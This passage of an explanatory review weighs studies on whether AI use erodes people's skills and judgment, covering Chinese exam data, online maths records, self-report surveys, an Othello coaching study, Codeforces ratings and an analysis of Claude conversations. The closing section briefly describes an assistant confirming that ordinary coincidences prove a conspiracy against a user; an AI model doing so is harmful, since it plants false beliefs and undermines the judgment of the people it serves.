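The results also don't suggest that the damage grows without limit. The loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. It shrank by a similar amount among students who had started in October 2022, even as they continued using AI. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may have adapted.

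The evidence on entrance exams is weaker than that on monthly exams because students take each entrance exam only once, leaving no series of scores from before and after they started using AI. The researchers used each student's last monthly exam before they started using AI as the baseline. The two-year figures also depend on students who had started by June 2023, when few people in the county used AI. Across all users, most of whom had started later, the average loss on both entrance exams was 7%.

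These exams measured knowledge and problem-solving in school subjects, not judgment. The losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography, averaging 27%, and smallest in Chinese, at 9%.

### What could mislead in the Chinese results

The results depend on when students started using AI, which they reported from memory in June 2025. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if students had started earlier than they said, their exam scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, which did not happen. If they had started later than they said, the decline would look more gradual than it was, but its final size would be about right.

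This argument doesn't apply to students who used their own results to guess when they started using AI. A student who had used AI on and off, and whose marks fell one spring, might remember starting that spring. The reported start date would then match the decline, whatever had caused it.

The comparison group is another concern. As AI spread, the share of students who had not tried it fell from nearly all to about a fifth, or roughly 5,000. The main analysis compared users only with students who never tried AI during the study, though adding those who had not started yet made little difference. Users and never-users had similar family backgrounds and earlier scores. But a student who avoids AI while most classmates use it may have strict parents or be unusually determined, and either could matter more as exams approach.

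Some students who reported never using AI may also have been hiding their use, since the education bureau designed the survey and teachers sent it out. If so, their lower exam scores would bias the result in the other direction, making the estimated loss too small.

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes says some other event may have both pushed students toward AI and hurt their results. For example, many parents in parts of China migrate for work, and their children's schoolwork suffers. Those children might also turn to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that large drops are extremely rare without AI. Only five students who were not using it saw their average fall by more than 20% within six months. Demombynes accepts that such events can't explain the whole result, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

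He also calls the size of the effect extraordinary. The drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, whereas a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31. The drop is so large partly because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less from student to student than scores in one subject do, so the same drop amounts to more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations.

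That is still very large. In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics was more than four times the loss that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey (0.19). Strömberg and colleagues note that their result resembles the Turkish loss of 17%, but the two are similar only as percentages of the average score. Those percentages depend on how the exam is marked, so they are a poor way to compare exams from different countries.

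So much damage is also hard to explain by shorter homework alone, because the students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, that skipping it makes later lessons harder to absorb, and that students who outsource homework may outsource other work too. All three explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them separately.

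Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote the monthly exams and could have changed them as their classes changed. However, the loss was about 23% on county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions.

Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5% on monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. This pattern is evidence that AI caused at least some of the harm, though students chose how much to use it. The direction of the effect is credible, partly because it agrees with the Turkish experiment. The size still needs to be confirmed in another place, preferably one where researchers can observe AI use directly.

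People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Random assignment avoids this problem, and some researchers have used it for a whole university course. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. Students may have used the tutor instead of doing activities that would have taught them more. But if final grades included coursework, they don't measure how well students perform without AI, because students could have used the tutor for that coursework.

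### Fast homework with high scores

Strömberg and colleagues had no record of what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred how students used AI from the completion times and scores that the homework platform recorded.

Students who were not using AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment. The researchers therefore classified AI users who finished in less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework, and those who finished in less than 45 as outsourcing all of it. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% outsourced their homework by this measure, and 50% outsourced all of it. These students got very high homework scores and very low exam scores. Their homework scores were about as high as expected for chatbot answers, since Chinese models answered around 90% of school questions correctly in a separate test.

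Among students without AI, those who took longer scored higher on both homework and exams. Finishing unusually fast with an unusually high score therefore suggests that the student didn't do the work themselves. Neither sign is suspicious on its own, since a strong student may finish quickly and a hard-working one may score well.

AI also made homework scores a misleading measure of learning. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worst on exams.

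The AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time, and did better on the homework. Their earlier exam scores had been about average, so they were not simply the best students.

People disagree about what this means. The essay *the 50 percent problem* (2026) quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do as well or better once you control for study time. The essay replies that this control erases the main finding. The reply is right about the overall effect, because AI shortened the time students spent on homework, and comparing only students who spent equal time leaves out the main way AI could have harmed them.

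The comparison is still useful for working out how the harm happens. It suggests that students lose out by skipping the work, and that using AI while still doing the work does them little harm. Even that is uncertain, because students who kept up their hours may have had watchful parents or known better how to learn with AI. Long hours were also rare, with only four students spending more than 65 minutes on homework once they had used AI for more than five months, according to an email from Strömberg quoted in the essay.

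Researchers could look for the same combination in other records if the tasks are similar, the normal time without AI is known and each result is scored, as in a programming course. Asking a chatbot whether to accept a job offer meets none of these conditions, since such a decision has no usual time and nobody scores it.

Even on homework, time is an imperfect measure. The platform counted the minutes between collecting an assignment and submitting it, so a student who copied an answer and took a break before submitting it would appear to have spent that time working. The combination can suggest who skipped the work, but only closed-book exams showed what those students could do alone.

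### Problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot

Strömberg and colleagues had to rely on students to report when they started using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two types of problem using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year.

Word problems are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand over to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A weaker group of students or a change to the platform would probably affect both types, so the comparison would cancel it out.

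Before ChatGPT, the gap between the two types was stable or moving slightly in the opposite direction. Afterward, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over 11 quarters, the researchers' estimate gives

*remaining time = e^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73*

which is a reduction of about 27% (26.9% before rounding, with a confidence interval from 19% to 34%). The reduction was 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, and there was no detectable change in fifth grade. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so this is the pattern one would expect if AI were responsible.

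Spending less time isn't harmful if students learn just as much. The researchers checked this with a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision at a testing center and others at home. Most of its questions depend on the student's earlier answers, so the researchers measured retention using only the one in 30 that don't.

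| Word problems relative to graph problems, change over 11 quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | About zero | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Under supervision, students became less likely to solve word problems. Their odds of answering correctly fell by an estimated 25%, but the confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 44%, because this result comes from only 6,698 answers. If students had previously got 70% of these questions right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring them down to 64%. The ends of the interval would give 57% and nearly 70%, so the data are compatible with both a serious loss and almost none.

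At home, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues regard this reversal as strong evidence that AI caused the whole pattern, because a worse curriculum or weaker students would lower scores in both settings. The reversal does suggest that students used AI during the test, which means an unsupervised online withdrawal test can show a gain while the ability it is meant to measure is falling.

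The study is less informative about why the supervised scores fell. Students' reading might have become worse for an unrelated reason, such as missed schooling during the pandemic. They would then do worse on word problems than on graph problems under supervision, and a chatbot would hide the difference at home. Rismanchian and colleagues found no sign of such a trend before ChatGPT, but their retention data begin only in 2020 and are too sparse to reveal a small one.

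The records on study time and on retention also come from different groups of students, and neither set shows who used AI. The researchers therefore can't tell whether a student who pasted a problem into an AI tool later failed a similar one. They compare successive groups of students, so their results concern how much each group learned, not whether any student lost an ability. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

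The method is still valuable because it detects a change in behavior without asking people about it. But it may not work for much longer. Rismanchian and colleagues note that newer AI systems can interpret images and control a web browser, so graph problems are becoming easier to hand over too. The method would also be hard to apply to judgment, because people can describe almost any decision to a chatbot in words. Researchers would need to find decisions that depend on something hard to describe in writing, such as how a patient looks or how a colleague behaved in a meeting.

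### Essay writers and support workers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is one of the best-known long studies. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays in several sessions, some with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with no tools, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. According to a summary by Strömberg and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments and had weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing.

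Neither the weaker recall nor the lower brain activity shows a loss of independent judgment. People naturally remember less of an essay that a chatbot helped them write, and their brains may be less active because they are doing less. How they write once ChatGPT is gone matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues tested this in a final session, when people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used no tools wrote with it. Only 18 people took part, split between the two arrangements, too few for a reliable result. The sessions were also spread over four months, so the study did not test four months of regular use.

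The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at one company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live customer conversations. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

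The assistant sometimes stopped working, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it kept some of their productivity gains. The less experienced ones had also begun to communicate more like the company's best agents. If the assistant had only been doing their work for them, their productivity should have fallen to its earlier level or lower.

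The outages have an advantage over many laboratory tests because agents were doing their normal jobs and had not chosen when to lose the assistant. But the outages covered one kind of work at one company, and the researchers did not randomly assign how many months each agent used the assistant. Tsipursky therefore regards the outages as suggestive evidence of retained skill.

Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next one. A student who copies a finished solution gets no such practice. This difference would explain why the agents gained while the Chinese students lost, but no study has tested it by varying only the amount of practice and feedback. The two groups' incentives also differed, since the agents had to satisfy a customer during the conversation, while the students could hand in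 homework without understanding it and face the consequences weeks later.

The result for support agents concerns a work skill that only partly involves judgment. Agents resolved issues quickly during outages of the assistant, which shows that they had learned something from its suggestions. It doesn't show whether they had become better or worse at noticing a bad suggestion, because the assistant made none during an outage.

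## Can users report the loss themselves?

A questionnaire is the quickest way to study what AI does to people's thinking, because it takes minutes, whereas a withdrawal test after months of use takes months. Researchers can also use questionnaires to ask about judgment directly, such as whether people check sources or question their own assumptions, while most tests so far have covered mathematics or coding. But people's descriptions of their own judgment may not match how well they judge.

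### How Gerlich scored critical thinking

One of the best-known surveys, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), covered 666 people in the United Kingdom recruited through social media. Those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores.

Accounts of the study differ on what those scores are, but the full questionnaire, printed in an appendix, contains no problems to solve. On the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025), in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, wrote that frequent users "demonstrated weaker critical thinking abilities", which sounds like a test result. Gerlich encourages this reading by describing the survey as drawing on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people work through everyday scenarios.

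The critical-thinking section consists of eight self-ratings on a six-point scale, including how often people compare several sources, how often they reflect on their own biases, and how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news. These ratings measure how people see their own judgment, so on the last question an overconfident person counts as a better critical thinker than a modest person with the same ability.

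The size of the correlation is also unclear. Gerlich reports −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The −0.49 may come from a single question about evaluating sources, since the text gives −0.494 for that question. The table that should compare critical-thinking scores across levels of AI use has no row for AI use. Gerlich (2025), in *Correction*, replaced a different table that had duplicated this one and said the conclusions were unaffected, but the two correlations still conflict.

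Gerlich also concluded that cognitive offloading partly explains the link between AI use and critical thinking. This comes from a mediation analysis, which splits an association into two parts:

*total association = direct part + part that runs through offloading*

Here, the figures were −0.42 = −0.17 + (−0.25), so offloading accounts for about 60% of the total. However, the offloading questions were about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, not AI. The AI questions gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so they covered much more than chatbots. In one of the two tables, the correlation between AI use and offloading is 0.89. At that level, the two sets of questions measure nearly the same habit, and the analysis can't reliably separate their effects. The analysis also assumes that AI use leads to offloading and that offloading weakens thinking,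 so it can't be evidence for that order.

None of the questions were about whether people's thinking had changed. That came up only in interviews with 50 of the participants. One said that using AI more made them feel less need to solve problems alone: "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." This might be accurate, but nobody tested that participant's critical thinking.

### Less effort at work

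In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The survey covered particular tasks, which people may remember better than their general habits. Each participant described up to three tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. Participants said yes for 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

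People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale halved the odds (the coefficient was −0.69, and e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50). For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. One more point of confidence in the AI would lower them to about 0.75, which is a 43% chance. Each extra point in people's confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%.

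Lee and colleagues also asked people how much effort their thinking took compared with working without AI. For each of six kinds of thinking, people reported less effort in most of their examples, from 55% for evaluating quality to 79% for organizing and summarizing ideas.

Reported effort doesn't measure ability, and Lee and colleagues list several reasons why people might report less effort. They may do as much critical thinking as before but find it easier with help, hand some of it to the AI, or do less of it. They may also confuse the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically about it, and the researchers found that some participants did.

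The reasons participants gave for not thinking critically support the same conclusion. Among them, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they had no time, including one who worked in sales and risked losing the job by missing a daily quota. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. Only this last reason clearly concerns ability, and people who never knew a subject haven't lost the ability to judge answers about it.

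News coverage made the findings sound more like evidence of deskilling than they were. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted the paper as saying that automation leaves people "atrophied and unprepared". In the paper, those words summarize Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The survey did not measure anyone's ability before or after they used AI.

### When frequent users score higher

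*Thinking Less, Trusting More*, by Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), seems to support Gerlich. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students whose routine AI use was one standard deviation higher reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection on their coursework, 0.41 less critical thinking, and 0.21 less need to understand why things work. Students who were more confident with computers and more comfortable with risk tended to use AI more. Experience with AI did not seem to protect students.

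*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship. Frequent users scored higher on the paper's 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use, developed through six studies with 1,341 people.

| Survey | What people rated | Frequent AI users scored |
|---|---|---|
| Gerlich | Comparing sources, questioning information and their own biases | Lower |
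| Choudhuri and colleagues | Reflection, need for understanding and critical thinking in coursework | Lower |
| Lau and colleagues | Verifying AI answers, wanting to know how AI works, reflecting on the consequences of relying on it | Higher |

The choice of questions could produce this reversal even if the people did not differ. A student might use a chatbot every day, know its usual mistakes and check its answers, but no longer puzzle over difficult textbook passages. She would score high on critical thinking in AI use and low on reflection in coursework, and both scores could be accurate. A classmate who avoids AI has little reason to learn how it works and no AI answers to verify.

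Even in the survey by Lee and colleagues, participants reported less effort on some tasks and more on others. Many said AI made it easier to gather information, but 56 said they spent more effort checking its answers because they could be wrong. A researcher's conclusion about whether people were thinking less or more could therefore depend on which task the questions covered.

The surveys also recruited different people, so the questions may not be the whole explanation. Giving all three sets of questions to the same group would settle this.

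Lau and colleagues compared their scale with behavior, which the other two surveys did not do. People with higher scores verified information more often and in more ways during a fact-checking task with a chatbot, and they were better at judging what was true. This is evidence that the scale measures something about judgment. But participants had the chatbot during the task, so the result is about assisted performance. Someone could be good at checking a chatbot's answers and still struggle to reach a conclusion without one.

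### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

People who find thinking difficult or unpleasant may use AI more for that reason. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, some people accepted the AI's output because they doubted they could do a task, such as writing a legal letter, themselves. Less confident students in the course on mathematical proof also used AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that trust leads to use and that use reduces reflection. But use and reflection would also be negatively correlated if students who reflected less had turned to AI more, and the researchers acknowledge that they found associations, not causes.

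Something else may also cause both heavy use and low scores. In Gerlich's survey, more educated people used AI less (a correlation of −0.34) and had higher critical-thinking scores (0.34). The standard formula for removing the influence of education gives

*adjusted correlation = (−0.49 − (−0.34 × 0.34)) ÷ (1 − 0.34²) ≈ −0.42*

so education explains only a small part of the relationship, if −0.49 is the right starting figure. Age, occupation and personality could explain more of it. Younger people in the survey used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, and they may have rated it lower before they ever used AI.

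People also judge their own ability poorly after using a tool, as the experiments on inflated self-ratings after web searches showed. AI may have a similar effect. Choudhuri and colleagues cite studies by Prather and colleagues in which programming students who used AI worked faster and felt more confident, but had trouble finding errors and explaining their own solutions. Inflated confidence would hide a loss among heavy users, so it can't explain why they rate themselves lower in some surveys. But people who have read that AI makes its users lazy may judge themselves too harshly.

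A loss of judgment may be especially hard to notice. A person who can no longer run a kilometer will know it, but one who has stopped spotting weak arguments may come across fewer arguments that seem weak, and so could honestly report no change.

People may also misreport what they do with AI. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (Singh, 2026), surveyed students said they used AI mainly to clarify concepts and brainstorm, not to produce finished work. Homework records in the Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues suggested that most long-term AI users were outsourcing their homework. The two studies covered different students, so both findings could be right, but students have an obvious reason to play down copying.

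Finally, each correlation between AI use and critical thinking comes from a single questionnaire, so anything that affects how a person answers can affect both measures. People who think of themselves as lazy may report heavy AI use and little reflection, whatever they actually do, which would create a negative correlation. People who tend to choose high numbers on every scale would make the correlation more positive, which might contribute to the result Lau and colleagues found.

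Choudhuri and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether a single underlying factor explained most of the variation in the answers. It explained 26.6%, well below the usual warning level of 50%. That makes it unlikely that bias dominated the answers, but a smaller bias could still inflate the correlations.

A better approach is to test people's thinking. Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and gave them seven short reasoning problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants averaged 68%, and those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36).

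This study comes closest to checking whether people can report a loss themselves, but its sample is far too small. With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to +0.07, so there may be no relationship. Only 20 of the 22 said they had solved the problems without AI. The study also tested people only once, so someone who blames AI for their impatience and solves three problems out of seven might have solved three before they ever used it. To validate reports of loss, researchers would have to test people before and after months of use and check whether those who reported a decline were the ones whose scores fell.

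### Surveying the same people again

The correlations with AI use in these surveys all describe people at one point in time. A survey that followed the same people could help show whether heavy use or weak thinking comes first. Suppose students answer the same questions in September and March. If AI use reduces reflection, students who used it most in September should report a larger fall in reflection by March than classmates who started with the same reflection score. If students who reflect less turn to AI, those with low reflection scores in September should increase their use more than those with high scores.

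Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine AI use weakens students' habits of thought, which makes them rely on AI even more. A survey given only once can't detect this cycle because it doesn't show which change came first.

Repeated surveys need a scale that gives stable scores when nothing has changed. Lau and colleagues found that people who answered their scale more than once got similar scores (good test-retest reliability). This makes the scale suitable for following people over time, but it doesn't show how months of AI use affect them.

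Repeating a questionnaire doesn't make people better judges of themselves. After six months of using an AI, a person might know more about the AI's mistakes and realize how seldom they check for them. Their self-rating would then fall even if they were checking more than before, so researchers would need to repeat a test as well as the questionnaire.

### What people can report

Surveys are much better at recording what people want, feel and worry about than at detecting whether their judgment has eroded. The students in Singh's survey worried that AI might erode critical thinking and strongly supported teaching AI literacy in their courses. Their answers are useful to a university deciding what to teach, whether or not any erosion has occurred.

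People can also explain why they delegate. One programmer told Lee and colleagues that he made sure he understood ChatGPT's solution so he could do it himself next time. A marketing worker said that checking and rewriting the AI's text was another team's job. Their interaction logs might look alike, and a researcher would have to ask them to find out that one was trying to learn.

People can also directly report distress when the assistant is missing. Bari and colleagues found that a substantial number of their participants felt uncomfortable without AI. They also describe earlier work that measures AI dependence by asking about withdrawal-like discomfort, negative consequences, and preoccupation with AI.

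Discomfort is different from lost ability, since people may hate working without an assistant and still do it well, or feel fine and make serious mistakes. But asking about discomfort would make withdrawal tests easier to interpret, because it would help show whether people who did badly were just reacting to the sudden loss of the assistant.

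## Which patterns in conversation logs go with weaker performance later?

Interaction logs let researchers study behavior without relying on people's memory or self-assessment. A log might show that someone keeps asking for finished answers, seldom tries a problem first, or seeks permission for everyday decisions. Any of these could be an early sign of eroding judgment or a harmless habit. Few studies have compared such patterns with how well the same people perform without AI, and the two that provide most of the evidence measured skill at board games and programming. The largest study of judgment in conversation logs did not test how people performed without AI.

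### What a valid signal has to predict

A pattern in a log is a valid signal only if it helps predict the same person's later unassisted performance once researchers have taken that person's starting ability into account. In its simplest form, they would estimate

*later unassisted score = a + b × starting unassisted score + c × signal*

across many people. The signal adds information if c is clearly different from zero and stays so in a new group of people.

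Suppose users who mostly ask for finished answers average 50% on a later test, while other users average 70%. If the groups already averaged 50% and 70% before using the assistant, asking for finished answers identifies weaker users but isn't evidence of decline. If both groups started at 70%, it is a warning sign of decline. A crude measure of starting ability only partly solves this problem, because asking for finished answers can still reflect differences in ability that the measure missed.

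A signal can pass this test without causing weaker performance. Passing would be enough to decide whom to assess more closely, but getting people to change the habit it reflects would help only if that habit were the cause.

Researchers should also check any automatic coding of conversations against human coders, as Fan recommends. Fan tried a shortcut, classifying 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they require using only the leading verb in each. Two people who read a sample of 100 in full agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with the verb rule was only 0.49.

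In another pilot, Fan reanalyzed the chatbot conversations and grades of 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, and the group was too small to compare styles of use. Dedicated tutoring platforms avoid these problems by recording each step a student takes and testing the same skills repeatedly, but Fan found no equivalent for general-purpose assistants.

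### Thinking aloud and asking for the move

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how adults talked to an assistant with how well they later did without it. Participants worked on a board-game puzzle with a chat assistant available, then on one or two related puzzles alone. The assistant acted as a coach but would give the answer to anyone who asked, and the researchers gave it the best next move so that its advice would be reliable.

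Three AI models labeled each message by its function, and the majority decided. "Thinking aloud" meant stating some of one's own reasoning, such as a move one was considering and why. A "solution request" asked what to do next. On a blind sample of 150 messages, the models' agreement with a human coder was very high for solution requests (a kappa of 0.94) and fair to good for thinking aloud (0.62). The researchers then calculated, for each person,

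*share of thinking aloud = messages that include thinking aloud ÷ all the person's messages*

and did the same for solution requests. One message could count as both.

The exploratory study analyzed 139 people and used Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The 79 people who made at least two of the three best moves on the unassisted puzzle had thought aloud more than the other 60. They also asked for solutions, but they included some reasoning in 8.6% of those requests, compared with 1.4% for the others.

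Li and colleagues then tested both patterns in Othello, where players capture discs by trapping them between their own. This time 111 people used the assistant and had to send it at least five messages. Their unassisted score was the average number of discs, out of 64, that they held at the end of each of two puzzles. People who thought aloud more scored higher (a correlation of +0.36), and people who asked for solutions more often scored lower (−0.22).

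The same habits were related differently to scores on the assisted puzzle. The last three rows of the table use TurnStyle, a labeling scheme that other researchers had developed for other tasks. Li and colleagues used it as an exploratory check and did not compare its labels with human labels.

| Share of a person's messages | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with unassisted score |
|---|---|---|
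| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Solution requests | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Agreeing and giving a reason | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| Requests for information | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Requests for clarification | +0.15 | +0.14 |

Three conversations illustrate these numbers. One participant opened with "Where?!" and then wrote "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This person narrowly won the assisted puzzle with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another proposed moves and gave reasons, which let the assistant find and correct a misunderstanding about diagonal lines. That participant got 41 discs with help and averaged 36 alone. A third asked about general principles, such as whether to prefer edge squares, and never requested a solution. This participant lost the assisted puzzle badly, with 19 discs, and called the assistant unhelpful, but then averaged 36 alone.

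Among the 97 people who finished every puzzle, assisted and unassisted scores had a correlation of −0.31. The assistant could supply the best move, so a high assisted score partly reflected how often someone had asked for that move and played it. Ranking these people by assisted score would tend to put the weaker independent players near the top.

These correlations are too weak to use for assessing individuals. Squaring them gives the share of variation in people's ranking on the unassisted puzzles that each habit accounts for, which is about 13% for thinking aloud and 5% for solution requests.

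### The assistant's replies, and the question of cause

The assistant's side of the conversation showed a similar pattern. People whose assistant more often described the state of the board did better alone (+0.23), and people whose assistant more often named the best move did worse (−0.24). The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the label for describing the board was less reliable (kappa 0.51, compared with 0.81 for naming the move).

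These results are not independent evidence, because people largely got the kind of reply they asked for. Asking for a solution multiplied the odds of a direct answer by about 13. Li and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting real messages while keeping the board and the earlier conversation the same. Messages rewritten to request the next move got more direct answers, and those rewritten to ask about the previous move got more descriptions of the board. Nobody played an unassisted puzzle afterward, so the experiment did not test whether the wording or the reply affects later performance.

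When people thought aloud, small differences in wording were also linked to whether the assistant gave them the answer. When they named a square and asked whether it was any good, the odds that the assistant gave the answer were almost seven times as high as for other kinds of thinking aloud. A direct answer was much less likely when they asked why something had happened on the board. Neither kind of message predicted unassisted scores by itself, perhaps because most people sent so few of them.

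The study did not randomly assign participants to think aloud or ask for answers, so people who understood the board better may have had more to say about it. Adjusting for three measures taken before the assistant was available (whether the person's first move was correct, how confident they were in it, and how skilled they said they were) did not weaken the link between thinking aloud and later performance. But these measures barely predicted unassisted scores even among people who never had the assistant, so adjusting for them can't remove much of the effect of ability. A full practice puzzle beforehand would be a better baseline, and asking a random half of the participants to explain a move before each request would test whether thinking aloud helps.

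The Othello study also included a comparison group of 100 people who played all three puzzles without AI. On the puzzles that both groups played unassisted, the comparison group did about as well as the people who had used the assistant. People who often asked for solutions did not score reliably lower than the comparison group. Only those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages clearly differed from it, holding 1.8 more discs. Frequent requests for solutions therefore went with learning less than other users did, not with losing skill. The people who thought aloud may have done better because they were more engaged to begin with, since the comparison group contained both engaged and unengaged players.

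All of this took place in a single session, and the unassisted puzzles came straight after the assisted one. Othello requires planning and resisting tempting bad moves, but every position has a best move that a computer can find. The results are about problem-solving skill, and it is not known whether the same habits matter when people weigh evidence or make personal decisions.

### Programming practice and contest results

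*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses years of records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and enter contests that determine a rating like the one in chess. The records include each practice submission but no conversations with AI.

Yao therefore looked for traces that AI use might leave. People working alone usually submit a program, see it fail, fix it and try again, while those who paste in AI-written code often succeed on the first attempt but may be unable to repair the code quickly if it fails. Yao combined three measures into one score: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure. Before AI was available, higher-rated users scored slightly lower on this measure, even though skilled programmers might also be expected to succeed on the first attempt.

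The main comparison relates this score to how much each user's average rating rose after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for the user's earlier rating. It covers 6,690 people who stayed active. Among the 5,283 who had not appeared in two elite contests that prohibit AI, each additional unit of the score went with 12.24 fewer rating points. For a difference of one standard deviation, that is

*−12.24 × 1.48 ≈ −18 points*

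compared with an average gain of 300 points across all users. Among the 1,407 who had reached one of the elite contests, the estimate was −2.41 points per unit, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yao could measure reliably unassisted performance at one of those contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), because teams of three compete in person under supervision. Among contestants who started competitive programming after AI coding tools became available, those whose practice had shifted further toward the AI-like pattern before the contest were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.1 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. This estimate comes from only 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

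Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI screen out people who let AI replace their practice. Those who remain mostly use AI alongside their own effort, so the same pattern indicates lost practice in the open group and extra learning in the elite group. If Yao is right, no single cutoff for it would work for everyone.

The explanation is plausible, but the two results use different measures. The negative result in the open group is about how AI-like people's practice was, while the positive result at the ICPC is about how much it had changed. Yao found no clear relationship between change and rating gains in the open group. Change is the more relevant measure for detecting erosion in one person over time.

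The contrast between elite and other users is also fragile. A larger share of elite users dropped out of the sample for lack of activity (43% versus 34%), and with the loosest activity requirement, their result turned negative too. It is not certain that the pattern reflects AI, because practice did not shift abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and newer users differed most from older ones on fairly hard problems rather than on the easy ones where AI was most likely to succeed.

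The Codeforces comparison has a much better baseline than the Othello study, because a contest rating reflects years of performance, but its outcome measure is weaker. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, and the site had no rule against AI in them until September 2024 and does not enforce its current rule. The practice score and the later ratings also cover the same years, so the pattern does not come before the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the ICPC analysis, which avoids both problems, the supposed warning sign went with slightly better results.

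### Signs of surrendered judgment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied judgment more directly. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms that ordinary coincidences prove a conspiracy against them.
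- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral verdicts to the assistant, for example by asking it whether a partner is abusive and accepting the answer without further thought.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. Some users asked what to say at each step of a romance and sent the assistant's messages word for word.

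Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common was severe reality distortion potential, at about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Monitoring mainly work tasks would therefore miss most of the conversations where users' judgment is at risk.

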